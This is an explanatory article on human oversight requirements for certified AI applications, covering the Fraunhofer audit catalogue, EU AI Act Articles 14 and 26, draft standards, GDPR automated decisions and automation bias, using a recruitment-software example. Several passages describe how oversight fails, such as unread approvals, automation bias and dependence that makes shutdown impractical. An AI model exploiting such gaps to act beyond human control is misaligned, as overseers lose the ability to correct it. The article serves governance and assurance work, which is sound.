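# Human-in-the-loop requirements for certified AI applications

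## Certification and the two kinds of autonomy

A human-in-the-loop requirement obliges the makers or users of an automated system to give a person a role in its decisions. In the strict sense of the term, no decision takes effect until a person acts, as when a clerk approves each payment. In the looser human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system decides by default, and a person can prevent, change or reverse the result. Lawmakers have written such requirements into statutes, most prominently Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, and certification schemes for AI applications have adopted them too. An AI application here means the trained model together with the software, interface and work process around it.

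These rules refer both to the autonomy people are supposed to keep and to the degree of autonomy the system has. A designer or assessor needs to know how the two differ before asking whether a product respects them.

### What a certificate attests and who issues it

A certificate is an inspection body's statement that something met a list of written requirements when it was checked. Buyers of AI particularly need one because the data and models behind a product are usually too large and complex for them to test the seller's promises.

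*Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Cremers, Englander et al., 2019), a white paper from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the universities of Bonn and Cologne, is an early German plan for certifying AI. It names six areas that inspectors should audit: fairness, transparency, reliability, security, data protection, and autonomy and control. The last area concerns the autonomy of the person using the AI, not that of the machine. The white paper's question for this area is "Is autonomous, effective usage of the AI possible?" Fraunhofer's announcement of the paper, *Building trust in artificial intelligence*, words it more plainly: does the user retain full and effective autonomy over the application?

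Accredited inspectors were to work from an audit catalogue. The team hoped to publish it in early 2020, but it appeared in German in 2021 and in English in 2023, as Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues' *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The inspectors would examine the whole application, including the software around the model. Cremers and colleagues point out that this software handles interaction with the user, works around the model's failures and reacts to emergencies. Examining the model alone is therefore not enough to judge human control.

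Providers seek certificates of this kind voluntarily, to win trust. Conformity assessment, by contrast, is the procedure that shows whether a product meets legal requirements, and the AI Act makes it compulsory for "high-risk" systems, those that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps which procedure applies to which product. For high-risk systems in education, employment and several other fields, providers follow "internal control", which means they assess their own product without an outside body. Providers of biometric systems may do the same only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (European standards cited in the EU's Official Journal, which create a legal presumption of conformity) or equivalent common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation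 that a national authority has appointed for such work. For AI in medical devices, machinery and other regulated products, the law on those products sets the procedure.

A voluntary certificate for a recruitment tool may therefore involve more outside scrutiny than the assessment the law requires. Its value depends on the certifier. Through accreditation, a national accreditation body attests that a certifier is competent for a given kind of assessment. Jacobs and colleagues distinguish the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services (EN ISO/IEC 17065) from the one for bodies that certify management systems (EN ISO/IEC 17021-1). Anyone relying on a certificate should check which kind it is, because a management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs its procedures and is poor evidence that a reviewer can actually stop a particular product. A substantial modification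 of a high-risk system also triggers a new conformity assessment.

Much of the European system is not yet in place. The AI Act applies in part and will take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026. EU legislators cite delays in preparing standards and setting up national assessment frameworks in the recitals to the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed the timetable. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that authorities might not be able to start designating notified bodies under the Act until early 2027.

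### Four roles in a recruitment case

Suppose a retailer receives 200 applications for a sales job and uses software to rank them. The company that developed the software and sells it under its own name is the provider. The retailer, which uses it under its own authority, is the deployer. A recruiter who reviews the ranking and can change it is the overseer. The 200 applicants are affected persons because the software's output affects their lives, though they may never see its interface. One organisation can hold two of these roles. If the retailer had commissioned the software and put it into service under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer.

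The division matters because the people with power over the system are not the people exposed to its decisions. The provider decides which controls exist, and the deployer decides who may use them. According to the trade publication TechRound, the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to staff with authority to intervene. The recruiter may have every control she needs while an applicant has none. An assessor who asks only about "the user" will miss this, and most of the white paper's own safeguards concern users. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) addresses the problem with a template for justifying that a system is ethically acceptable. The assessor first identifies the "autonomy risk-bearers" and then argues, group by group, that the system places no undue constraint on them. The template separates constraints on rational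 control from constraints on physical control. A recruiter who can move a candidate up the list but has no idea why the software put him at the bottom has physical control but lacks much of the rational control.

### Choosing goals and choosing means

Cremers and colleagues describe human autonomy as the capability for morally relevant self-determination. It covers decisions about one's own legal position and the freedom to choose one's goals and the means of reaching them. The recruiter sets a goal when she decides that the shop needs someone patient more than someone experienced. She chooses a means when she decides to assess applicants' patience by telephone instead of from a CV. Both decisions depend on her seeing the situation as it is, so her ability to perceive it is also part of her autonomy.

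System autonomy, a more modest notion, is the extent to which an application acts without a person's confirmation or supervision. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat it as a design decision, separate from what the system can do. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only call a calculator has a great deal if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. Developers can therefore lower a system's autonomy without switching to a weaker model. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) reports that engineers in the car industry grade driving systems partly by how bounded their environment is and partly by how much they rely on a human as fallback.

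The white paper distinguishes the two kinds of autonomy by whether a system chooses its goals or only the means to reach them. It describes robots and vehicles that people call autonomous as "only capable of choosing the means and not the actual goal", with their apparent autonomy to act derived from human goals. This fits a delivery robot that picks its own route to an address, but it fits the recruitment software less well. The retailer wants a good salesperson, and the software must turn "good" into something it can score. If its model learned from the records of past hires, its working definition of a good salesperson comes from those records, and perhaps nobody at the retailer ever chose it.

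Feng and colleagues give an example with the same difficulty, in which a user asks an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the second-highest of their five levels of autonomy, the agent selects the literature, refines the research questions and picks the datasets. It consults the user mainly for passwords and for approval of the report's format. Formally the agent has chosen only means, but it has also decided much of what the question covers. The white paper's distinction works better as an instruction to designers than as a description of machines. People should define the goal precisely enough that the agent's choice of means cannot change it unnoticed.

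### How the two autonomies conflict

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that a system can gain autonomy only through less frequent or weaker outside direction, which implies that human and system autonomy must conflict. The argument is close to true by definition, but it concerns oversight, and a person can give up oversight of a task without losing self-determination. By contrast, *Automation in Human-Machine Networks* (2017) found that well-allocated automation strengthened human agency in the three applications it examined, because machines gathered and summarised information and people could concentrate on reasoned choices. That finding depends on which tasks are automated. A recruiter loses nothing she values when software takes over typing names into a spreadsheet, but she loses a goal if she no longer decides what makes a good colleague.

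Cremers and colleagues list four ways in which an application enters human decisions, and the loss takes a different form in each.

The application may suggest decisions. The recruiter remains free to invite any applicant, but if she reads only the top twenty of 200 files, the software's ranking has excluded the other 180 applicants, even though it didn't formally reject them.

The system may generate control commands and perhaps execute them. Here the software sends the rejection letters itself, so any correction comes after the applicant has read the letter. Of the four, this is the clearest case of a system acting in a person's place.

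An AI application may also talk to people directly, as chatbots and virtual assistants do. The white paper's concerns about excessive trust and emotional ties are most pressing here. *AI-Mediated Self*, a 2026 review of research on human-computer interaction, adds a less visible danger, the manipulation of perceived autonomy. The review implies that a person's feeling of being in charge is weak evidence that she is. An assessor who only asks recruiters whether they feel in control may therefore not learn whether they are.

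Finally, the deployer may build the application into a work process. If the software fills the recruiter's queue and her manager sets targets by its speed, she has less room for judgement, although no single output compels her. The same review describes a gradual transfer of responsibility that ends in "moral passivity", where people stop engaging with the moral side of a decision. Changing the model will not fix this, because the cause is how the deployer has organised the work.

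### What guaranteeing both can mean

A promise to guarantee the autonomy of both people and the system makes sense if the two kinds of autonomy are different. If they were the same, the promise would contradict itself whenever the recruiter and the software disagreed. People always keep the ability to see what the system is doing, refuse it, correct it and switch it off. The system may act without asking, within a limit that someone has justified.

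*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) compares six prominent sets of AI principles and concludes that human autonomy should be promoted, while the autonomy of machines should be restricted and made "intrinsically reversible". Its example is a pilot who can turn off the autopilot and regain full control of the aircraft. Switching the autopilot on does not reduce the pilot's autonomy, because the pilot chose to delegate and can reverse that choice. Under this "decide-to-delegate" model, people may cede a decision for overriding reasons, such as efficacy, but they retain the power to decide again. Floridi and Cowls add that an informed decision to delegate requires knowing how the AI would act in the person's place. A recruiter who has never seen how the software treats unusual careers has not made an informed decision to delegate those cases to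 it.

In their white paper, Cremers and colleagues turn this into requirements an inspector can check. They ask for a clear division of tasks between application and user, information during operation that does not overwhelm the user, and secure ways to intervene when the user's autonomy is at risk. Users must also be able to revoke their consent to using the application. Cremers and colleagues want users to have several ways of using the application, as well as the option of switching it off completely, rather than just a choice between yes and no.

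The demand for graded options is important but easy to overlook. A retailer with 200 applicant files and one recruiter will hardly ever shut the software down, so an off-switch alone gives the recruiter no practical choice. She has a real choice if she can also limit the software to checking for missing documents, or hide its ranking until she has formed her own view. The highest level in Feng and colleagues' scheme fails this requirement because the user can read activity logs but has no control except an emergency off-switch.

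The limit on the system needs its own justification, and the white paper uses proportionality as the test. Under this test, AI may not disproportionately restrict the autonomy of individuals or groups, and where interests conflict, someone must weigh them for the specific application. Feng and colleagues propose that developers submit an agent to an outside body for certification, along with an "autonomy case", a reasoned demonstration that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own tests and issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the agent's maximum level with a specific set of tools in a specific environment. A new tool or environment would require a renewal. The certificate would cover only the system's behavior. An agent could stay within its certified level and ask for approval as required, while the person responsible approves its requests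 without reading them.

### Whether a machine has autonomy worth protecting

Some critics reject the idea of protecting a system's autonomy. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, traced the term to philosophy in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018). There it refers to the capacity of persons to give themselves laws and choose their own goals. The group argued that only human beings have that capacity, so it is "somewhat of a misnomer" to apply the word to artefacts, however advanced. Helen Smith, Kerstin Eder and Jonathan Ives reach a similar conclusion using the *Terminator* films. *Hasta la vista baby*, a summary by their research group, the TAS Functionality Node, explains that even the films' adaptive killer robot hardly counts as autonomous, since another agent sets its goals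 and limits. They also think calling a system autonomous does practical harm, because it suggests that the system can answer for bad decisions and so draws attention away from those who designed, built and operated it.

The objection succeeds against the idea that software has its own claim to be left alone, and the white paper does not contest it. Cremers and colleagues call talk of a system's "autonomy to act" misleading, and they set aside machine rights as irrelevant to certifying specific applications. But a claim about people's autonomy remains. If the recruiter has chosen to let the software sort files by postcode overnight, a rule that forces her to confirm each one overrides her decision. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies insists that technology must honour the human ability to choose "whether, when and how to delegate", and a ban on all delegation would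 leave little of that choice.

A second reason to leave a system alone is that interference can make the outcome worse for the people it serves. Feng and colleagues suggest that where information is too complex for users to follow, their involvement may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. They present this as something a developer might be able to demonstrate in some scenarios, not as a finding. Anyone who wants the recruiter out of the loop should therefore have to show, for this application and this task, that her interventions do more harm than good. Without such evidence, the software has no protected sphere, and the retailer can narrow its permissions or switch it off without wronging it.

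## What laws and standards demand of human oversight

Whether a retailer must give its recruiter power over software that ranks job applicants depends first on the software's purpose. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. A system is also high-risk if it is a product regulated by an EU law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third-party assessment. Ranking job applicants is an Annex III use, so the software is high-risk and the oversight rules in Article 14 apply to it.

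### Finding the rule that applies

Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a clause excluding high-risk uses would not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider's own examples promote those uses. A system marketed for every kind of office work would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

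A deployer can also become a provider. Suppose the retailer builds an agent on a general-purpose chatbot to sift CVs, an example from *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report. The retailer has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, so it takes on the provider's obligations under Article 14.

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, as Data Protection Report quotes them, a person's part in the process "has no effect on the classification". Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that this is because a reviewer changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which people use it. Providers of high-risk systems are required to ensure human oversight, so that oversight cannot also exempt a system from the class.

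Article 6(3) is the one place where human review affects whether a system is classed as high-risk. It exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, and the provider makes that assessment itself. One exemption covers tools that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this leaves a gap, because a tool meant only to support a decision can still sway the person who makes it, and the exemption sets no standard for what the reviewer must do. Article 14 doesn't fill the gap because it applies only to high-risk systems. The provider must still document its assessment and register the system in an EU database, so an authority can ask for the reasoning later.

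For AI in physical products, how the AI Act's oversight rules apply depends on which section of Annex I lists the product law. Medical devices are in Section A, where Article 14 applies directly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved machinery to Section B. The Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, so the maker of an AI-controlled press should look there for its oversight duties. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if it only improves convenience or performance.

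### When the duties begin

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to the National Law Review. It postponed the high-risk obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk under Annex I, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

A high-risk system already on the market before the date that applies to it comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore run for years in a private company without ever having to meet Article 14. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. A private buyer who wants Article 14's protection for an older system has to put it in the contract.

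### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording, consolidated to 27 July 2026. Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems, including their human-machine interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. Controls that nobody could operate in time would not meet the requirement for effective oversight.

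Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, during both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies particularly to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. A provider therefore cannot use a recruiter's oversight as a substitute for sound training data.

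Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. Software that sends rejection letters on its own needs stronger oversight than software that suggests an order in which to read the files. The provider may build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the interface could hide the ranking until the recruiter has read the file, and the deployer could have a second recruiter reread a sample of rejected applications. In both cases the provider must identify the measure before the system goes on the market. An assessor can find the result in the technical documentation, which must contain an assessment of the oversight measures, and in the instructions for use, which must give deployers the information they need to carry out their part, according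 to *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a summary from VDE, a German technology association that sells advice on the subject.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable an overseer to do:

- Understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies. The recruiter should know, for instance, if the software handles career breaks badly.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking.
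- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 70 might be a probability, a percentile or neither.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state, one in which stopping causes no unacceptable harm.

The provider must enable all this "as appropriate and proportionate", which is open to interpretation. The maker of a ranking tool could reasonably argue that a simple pause function is enough to stop it, but the maker of a surgical robot could not.

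The first four paragraphs of Article 14 of the EU AI Act do not require a person to approve each decision. A human-on-the-loop arrangement can satisfy them if the person can actually intervene. Only paragraph 5, on remote biometric identification, forbids the deployer to act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, goes further and reads Article 14 as requiring an ability to override rather than a human presence. This fairly describes the design duty but understates the Act as a whole, because Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people to oversee the system.

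### What the deployer owes

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The AI Act does not define support. Authority alone is not enough, because a recruiter who may overrule any ranking but has 200 files to clear by five o'clock lacks the time to use that authority.

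The retailer must use the software according to its instructions, but may organise its own staff. If the provider prescribes a second reader for rejected files, the retailer decides who that is and when they read the files. If the retailer controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. Before introducing the system at work, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

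Under Article 26, if the retailer has reason to think that the software presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must also suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The recruiter who notices a pattern of bad rankings is often the first person to have such a reason, so the retailer needs a way for her to report it to someone who can suspend the system.

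A general staff course on AI does not satisfy the duty to assign competent overseers to high-risk systems. That duty is separate from the AI literacy rule in Article 4 of the Act, and stricter. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Omnibus softened this, and they now have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy.

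### Who checks compliance

The provider of the recruitment tool assesses its own compliance through internal control, so no outside body examines the override function before the tool goes on sale. *Article 43* allows the European Commission to extend assessment by notified bodies to employment, education and the other Annex III fields that now rely on internal control, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

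Until harmonised standards or common specifications exist, every provider of a biometric system needs a notified body. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, that body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation.

For products in Section A of Annex I, the ordinary product assessment covers compliance with Article 14. The Omnibus confirms that an AI safety component does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product law allows self-assessment based on harmonised standards, the manufacturer may still choose it, provided it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Notified bodies that already assess such products may also assess the AI in them, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028.

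Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and had four raters with AI backgrounds classify them. Most required a process or a document, and only a minority directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI. An assessor could therefore check off much of the list without learning whether the recruiter would notice a wrong ranking.

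### The draft standard on human oversight

Article 14 does not specify reaction times or error rates. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard, prEN 18229-3, that should turn the article into engineering requirements. In February 2026, human oversight was still in Part 1 of the draft, together with logging and transparency, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). By summer it had its own part. The German standards institute DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

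The enquiry is over, and the committee has to work through the comments before it can adopt a final text. The draft could still change a good deal. Another standard in the same programme, prEN 18286 on quality management, drew 1,288 comments during its enquiry and did not get enough votes from national members. Following the final text will create a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal.

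In the contents list that DIN publishes, human oversight starts from risk management, with headings on risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and "overload and conflict". Three categories of measures follow: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. None is called prior approval, but one heading in the clause on remote biometric identification refers to the technical prevention of unreviewed outputs.

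Other headings closely follow Article 14(4). Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output each have their own subclause, as does the transition to a safe state. Separating them makes sense, because a recruiter can disregard a score before acting on it, but reversing a rejection means contacting an applicant who has already received the letter. The clause on measures for deployers includes a heading on "limitations on residual risk", which suggests some limit on how much risk a provider may leave to its customers. Automation bias has two headings, one on awareness and one on testing. None of the headings gives a threshold, so a designer can use the list to check for missing topics but not to determine how good a control must be.

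The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already produced a guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*, based on the Act's June 2024 text.

The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 42105. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists it as a draft standard titled "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems", open for comment in Germany until 16 February 2026. ETUC reported a final ballot closing on 19 February. Its use in certification is limited because a guidance document offers advice and does not set requirements that a product can pass or fail. It may help a team outside the EU organise its work, but applying it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The same caution applies to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, which the European committee is considering adopting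 but does not intend to harmonise under the Act.

### When a decision counts as automated

Complying with Article 14 of the AI Act does not ensure that the retailer complies with data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and affect them significantly. Article 22 is mainly about whether a person really made the individual decision, while Article 14 is mainly about whether people can oversee the system effectively.

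SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores lenders use when they decide on loans. The lender makes the final decision. On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of the SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice looked at the whole process of granting a loan and asked whether the final decision rested decisively on the score. If it did, the decision is automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, even if someone at the bank had both the formal and the substantive power to decide otherwise.

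If the recruiter is trained and has full authority to override any ranking, yet invites the top twenty applicants every time, the software may satisfy Article 14 and the retailer Article 26, while the ranking still counts as an automated decision under the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities suggested in a 2021 opinion that qualified human oversight could secure compliance with Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, after SCHUFA, such oversight does not guarantee compliance. Conversely, if the recruiter reads every file and treats the score as one hint among several, Article 22 is unlikely to apply, but the software still fails Article 14 if she cannot find out what the score means.

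California and the United Kingdom also use human involvement to decide whether their rules on automated decisions apply. California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they define the human involvement that keeps a business outside those rules. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling.

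| Regime | What the person must know | What the person must do | What the person must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's capacities and limits, the risk of automation bias, and how to interpret the output | Monitor the system and address anomalies | The output and the system's operation, including by stopping it |
| California's regulations on automated decision-making technology | How to interpret and use the output to make the decision | Review and analyse the output and other relevant information | The decision itself, on the basis of that analysis |
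| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No list in the Act | Take a meaningful part in the decision | No list in the Act |

California's test is the most specific about how a reviewer must decide, because it requires the reviewer to consider more than the system's output. It has no equivalent of the AI Act's stop button. A larger difference is that genuine human review exempts a decision from the special rules on automated decisions in California and the UK, while it brings no such exemption under the AI Act. The exemption gives companies a reason to overstate what their reviewers do. A company that uses one recruitment tool in all three places therefore cannot rely on a single description of its human review.

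### Awareness of automation bias and the problem of proof

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They criticise the duty the Act places on providers. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, but people who are aware of a bias may still act on it. A provider might print a warning in the manual and consider the duty done. VDE's summary lists the item as "prevention of automation bias", which is much more than the wording requires.

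The provider, which bears the duty, also controls only some of the causes. Laux and Ruschemeier's list includes interface design, tiredness, workload, training, task complexity and accountability for outcomes. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the retailer decides how many files the recruiter must clear. Laux and Ruschemeier would close part of this gap by reading "competence" and "training" in Article 26 together with Article 14, so that deployers must also enable awareness to the extent that they control the causes. They call this interpretation plausible, but no court has confirmed it, since the duties do not yet apply.

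Enforcement is harder still because awareness is a state of mind and a single decision rarely proves bias. The recruiter may have followed a wrong ranking because she was biased, or because she examined the file and made the same mistake. Repeating her work as an experiment after a complaint would usually be too expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information given to overseers and the time stamps of their decisions. Time stamps showing two hundred confirmations in ten minutes, for example, would be telling evidence of bias.

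Sometimes people cannot agree on what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from research on fairness in hiring. A provider states that the selection rate for a minority group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software selects three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. Yet inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer could reasonably see no unfairness in numbers this small. EU discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the provider's threshold. If she accepts the output, it is hard to say whether she over-relied on the software or exercised her judgement.

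Laux and Ruschemeier themselves give part of the reply. Because Article 14 demands effective oversight, they reject the view that a provider need only supply information, whatever its effect. On that reading, a provider breaches the article if nobody absorbs its warning, so the weak verb matters less than it first appears.

Automation bias is also easier to prove when the question concerns a product rather than one disputed decision. An assessor can give a group of recruiters some deliberately wrong rankings and count how many they accept, without needing to know what any one recruiter was thinking. Researchers already measure the effect this way. Bauer cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Laux and Ruschemeier think such testing could become the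 gold standard, but they doubt that lawmakers and standards bodies would impose its cost on every high-risk system. The heading "Testing for automation bias" in prEN 18229-3 suggests that the committee is at least considering it. But planted errors work only where there is a clear right answer, so they would not resolve the dispute over the three women and four men.

Bauer is more pessimistic about regulators, who can see that a deployer assigned and trained someone but not whether that person could overturn a bad output. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, suggests relying on contracts instead. A provider could pledge to pay if the human fallback fails, although it is unclear how large a payment courts would enforce. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026, may help some injured people because it introduces disclosure duties and lets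 courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. It would do little for a rejected job applicant, since it covers harm such as injury and property damage but not a lost interview.

The cautious wording also has some merit. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may design systems that push overseers towards distrust, because Article 14 mentions the error of following a bad output but not that of rejecting a good one. A direct duty to reduce automation bias would strengthen that incentive if assessors measured nothing else. A recruiter who overrode every ranking would show no automation bias but would harm the applicants whom the software had ranked correctly. Any test for the bias therefore has to count both the correct outputs that overseers wrongly change and the wrong ones they accept.

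## Choosing which decisions need a person's approval

Outside remote biometric identification, Article 14 does not specify whether a person must approve each decision or may supervise a system that decides by itself. The product's designer has to decide, and an assessor has to judge the reasons. The Fraunhofer audit catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues includes a procedure for making this choice. The provider rates how far the application could restrict people, analyses what the division of tasks stops them from seeing or doing, and describes what would happen if someone switched the application off. The provider then chooses one of four levels of autonomy and justifies the choice.

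### Rating the protection requirement

The provider first sets a "protection requirement" of low, medium or high, according to how much damage the application could do. In the chapter on autonomy, the relevant damage is a restriction on people's ability to perceive a situation or to act. Poretschkin and colleagues give injuries and property damage only a marginal role here, so recruitment software can rate high even though it could not physically hurt anyone.

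An application rates low if it has little influence on what people perceive or do. Poretschkin and colleagues cite bird-call recognition and personal route planning as examples. The provider must justify a low rating but can then skip the closer examination.

A medium rating applies to an application that can strongly influence people, but only temporarily and at an acceptable risk. Examples include a fitness app that gives health advice, a talking doll and a news feed based on a reader's habits.

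The rating is high if the strong influence lasts for long periods or carries an unacceptable risk, or if the application limits people's ability to perceive or act. Examples include a self-driving vehicle with passengers, a system that decides university admissions without telling applicants it exists, and software that alters carers' voices so that patients with dementia believe they are talking to a relative.

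Some of these ratings are debatable. People read the same news stream for years, which is hard to call temporary. But whether a rating is medium or high matters less than whether it reaches medium, because at either level the provider must examine the same two risk areas: how people and software share the tasks, and how well people are informed.

A more serious difficulty is that the rating depends partly on how much human control the provider builds in, which it has yet to decide. Poretschkin and colleagues rate software that sets train fares automatically as potentially more damaging than software that only suggests a fare, and they assign a high requirement to applications that offer few or no ways to intervene. A provider could therefore claim a low rating by saying its product only makes suggestions, without ever checking whether anyone weighs them. It is safer to rate the application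 as if its outputs took effect without anyone reading them. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems similarly disregard the human reviewer when classifying a system.

### What the division of tasks takes away

For a medium or high rating, the provider lists the tasks it intends to give the application and identifies how each one could restrict people's options. In the catalogue's driving example, a lane-keeping system that doesn't recognise the orange markings at roadworks could stop the driver from following the diversion. Functions that monitor users also belong on the list, because people who know they are being monitored may act differently even if the software never makes a decision. For each restriction, the provider assesses the damage to the people concerned, including non-financial damage.

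The provider also describes what a partial or complete shutdown would mean once the organisation relies on the application, including whether users would have to take over at short notice and whether they could. Poretschkin and colleagues want the description to cover the long term too, because dependence can make a shutdown impossible in practice and so defeat the supervision. For example, a retailer whose recruiters have worked from a ranking for three years may find that none of them can sort 200 files without it, so nobody would be willing to use the stop button even though it still worked.

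After this analysis, the provider documents and justifies the intended division of tasks, comparing the application's autonomy with the user's in detail. It also records which groups had a say in the design and, if possible, which alternatives the team developed and compared. The alternatives are valuable evidence for an assessor because a provider that considered only one design can hardly show that a less autonomous version would have served people worse.

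### The catalogue's four levels

| Level | What the application does | What people do | Examples in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Assists, and starts nothing further without confirmation | Take every decision | Forecasts, decision support |
| Human-in-the-loop | Acts semi-autonomously, but completes no task without a person's operation or confirmation | Take part in most decisions and can intervene at any time | Personalised recommendations, suggested matches for faces in photos, suggested words or emoji |
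| Human-on-the-loop | Acts almost alone under normal conditions | Supervise, correct decisions afterwards and step in when something unexpected happens | Spam filters, automated credit decisions, fraud detection |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | Acts alone under all conditions, including errors | Decide whether to use it and perhaps set it up | High-frequency trading, robot vacuum cleaners |

A single missing function can move a product to a lower category in this table. For example, fraud detection is human-on-the-loop only if people can override its decisions afterwards. Otherwise, it is human-out-of-the-loop.

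Besides naming a level, the provider must explain what it means in this application and why it is appropriate, given the field, the context and the application's reliability. The provider must specify how people supervise the application, how much freedom they have to act, whether they must check outputs as part of their work, and how users and affected persons can complain. It must also show that meeting these specifications would reduce the risks it found to an acceptable level.

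Poretschkin and colleagues give no formula for choosing a level. Two providers of similar products could choose different levels and both satisfy an inspector, if each justified its choice well. The level can also change without any change to the software. If users trust the application too much, they stop supervising it properly, and it runs with more autonomy than its designers intended.

### Approval as a gate, veto as a switch

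The catalogue's definition of human-in-the-loop contradicts itself. Under this definition, the application cannot complete any task without a person's operation or confirmation. But the definition also describes people as taking part in only most decisions and correcting the application's automatic decisions afterwards. If the recruiter must confirm every rejection, there are no automatic rejections for her to correct.

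Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose removing the ambiguity by asking what happens if the person does nothing. She is in the loop if no decision can then take effect, and on the loop if the decision takes effect anyway, although she could have intervened. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

A mandatory signature is a gate because the decision cannot take effect without it, even if the person signs routinely. When a supervisor only watches, the decision takes effect unless she intervenes, so her supervision is not a gate, but it still has value because she would stop a bad decision.

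By this test, human control and human-in-the-loop are both gates in the catalogue, and differ mainly in how much the software does before it stops and waits. Human-on-the-loop is a switch, and the sentence about correcting automatic decisions applies to it.

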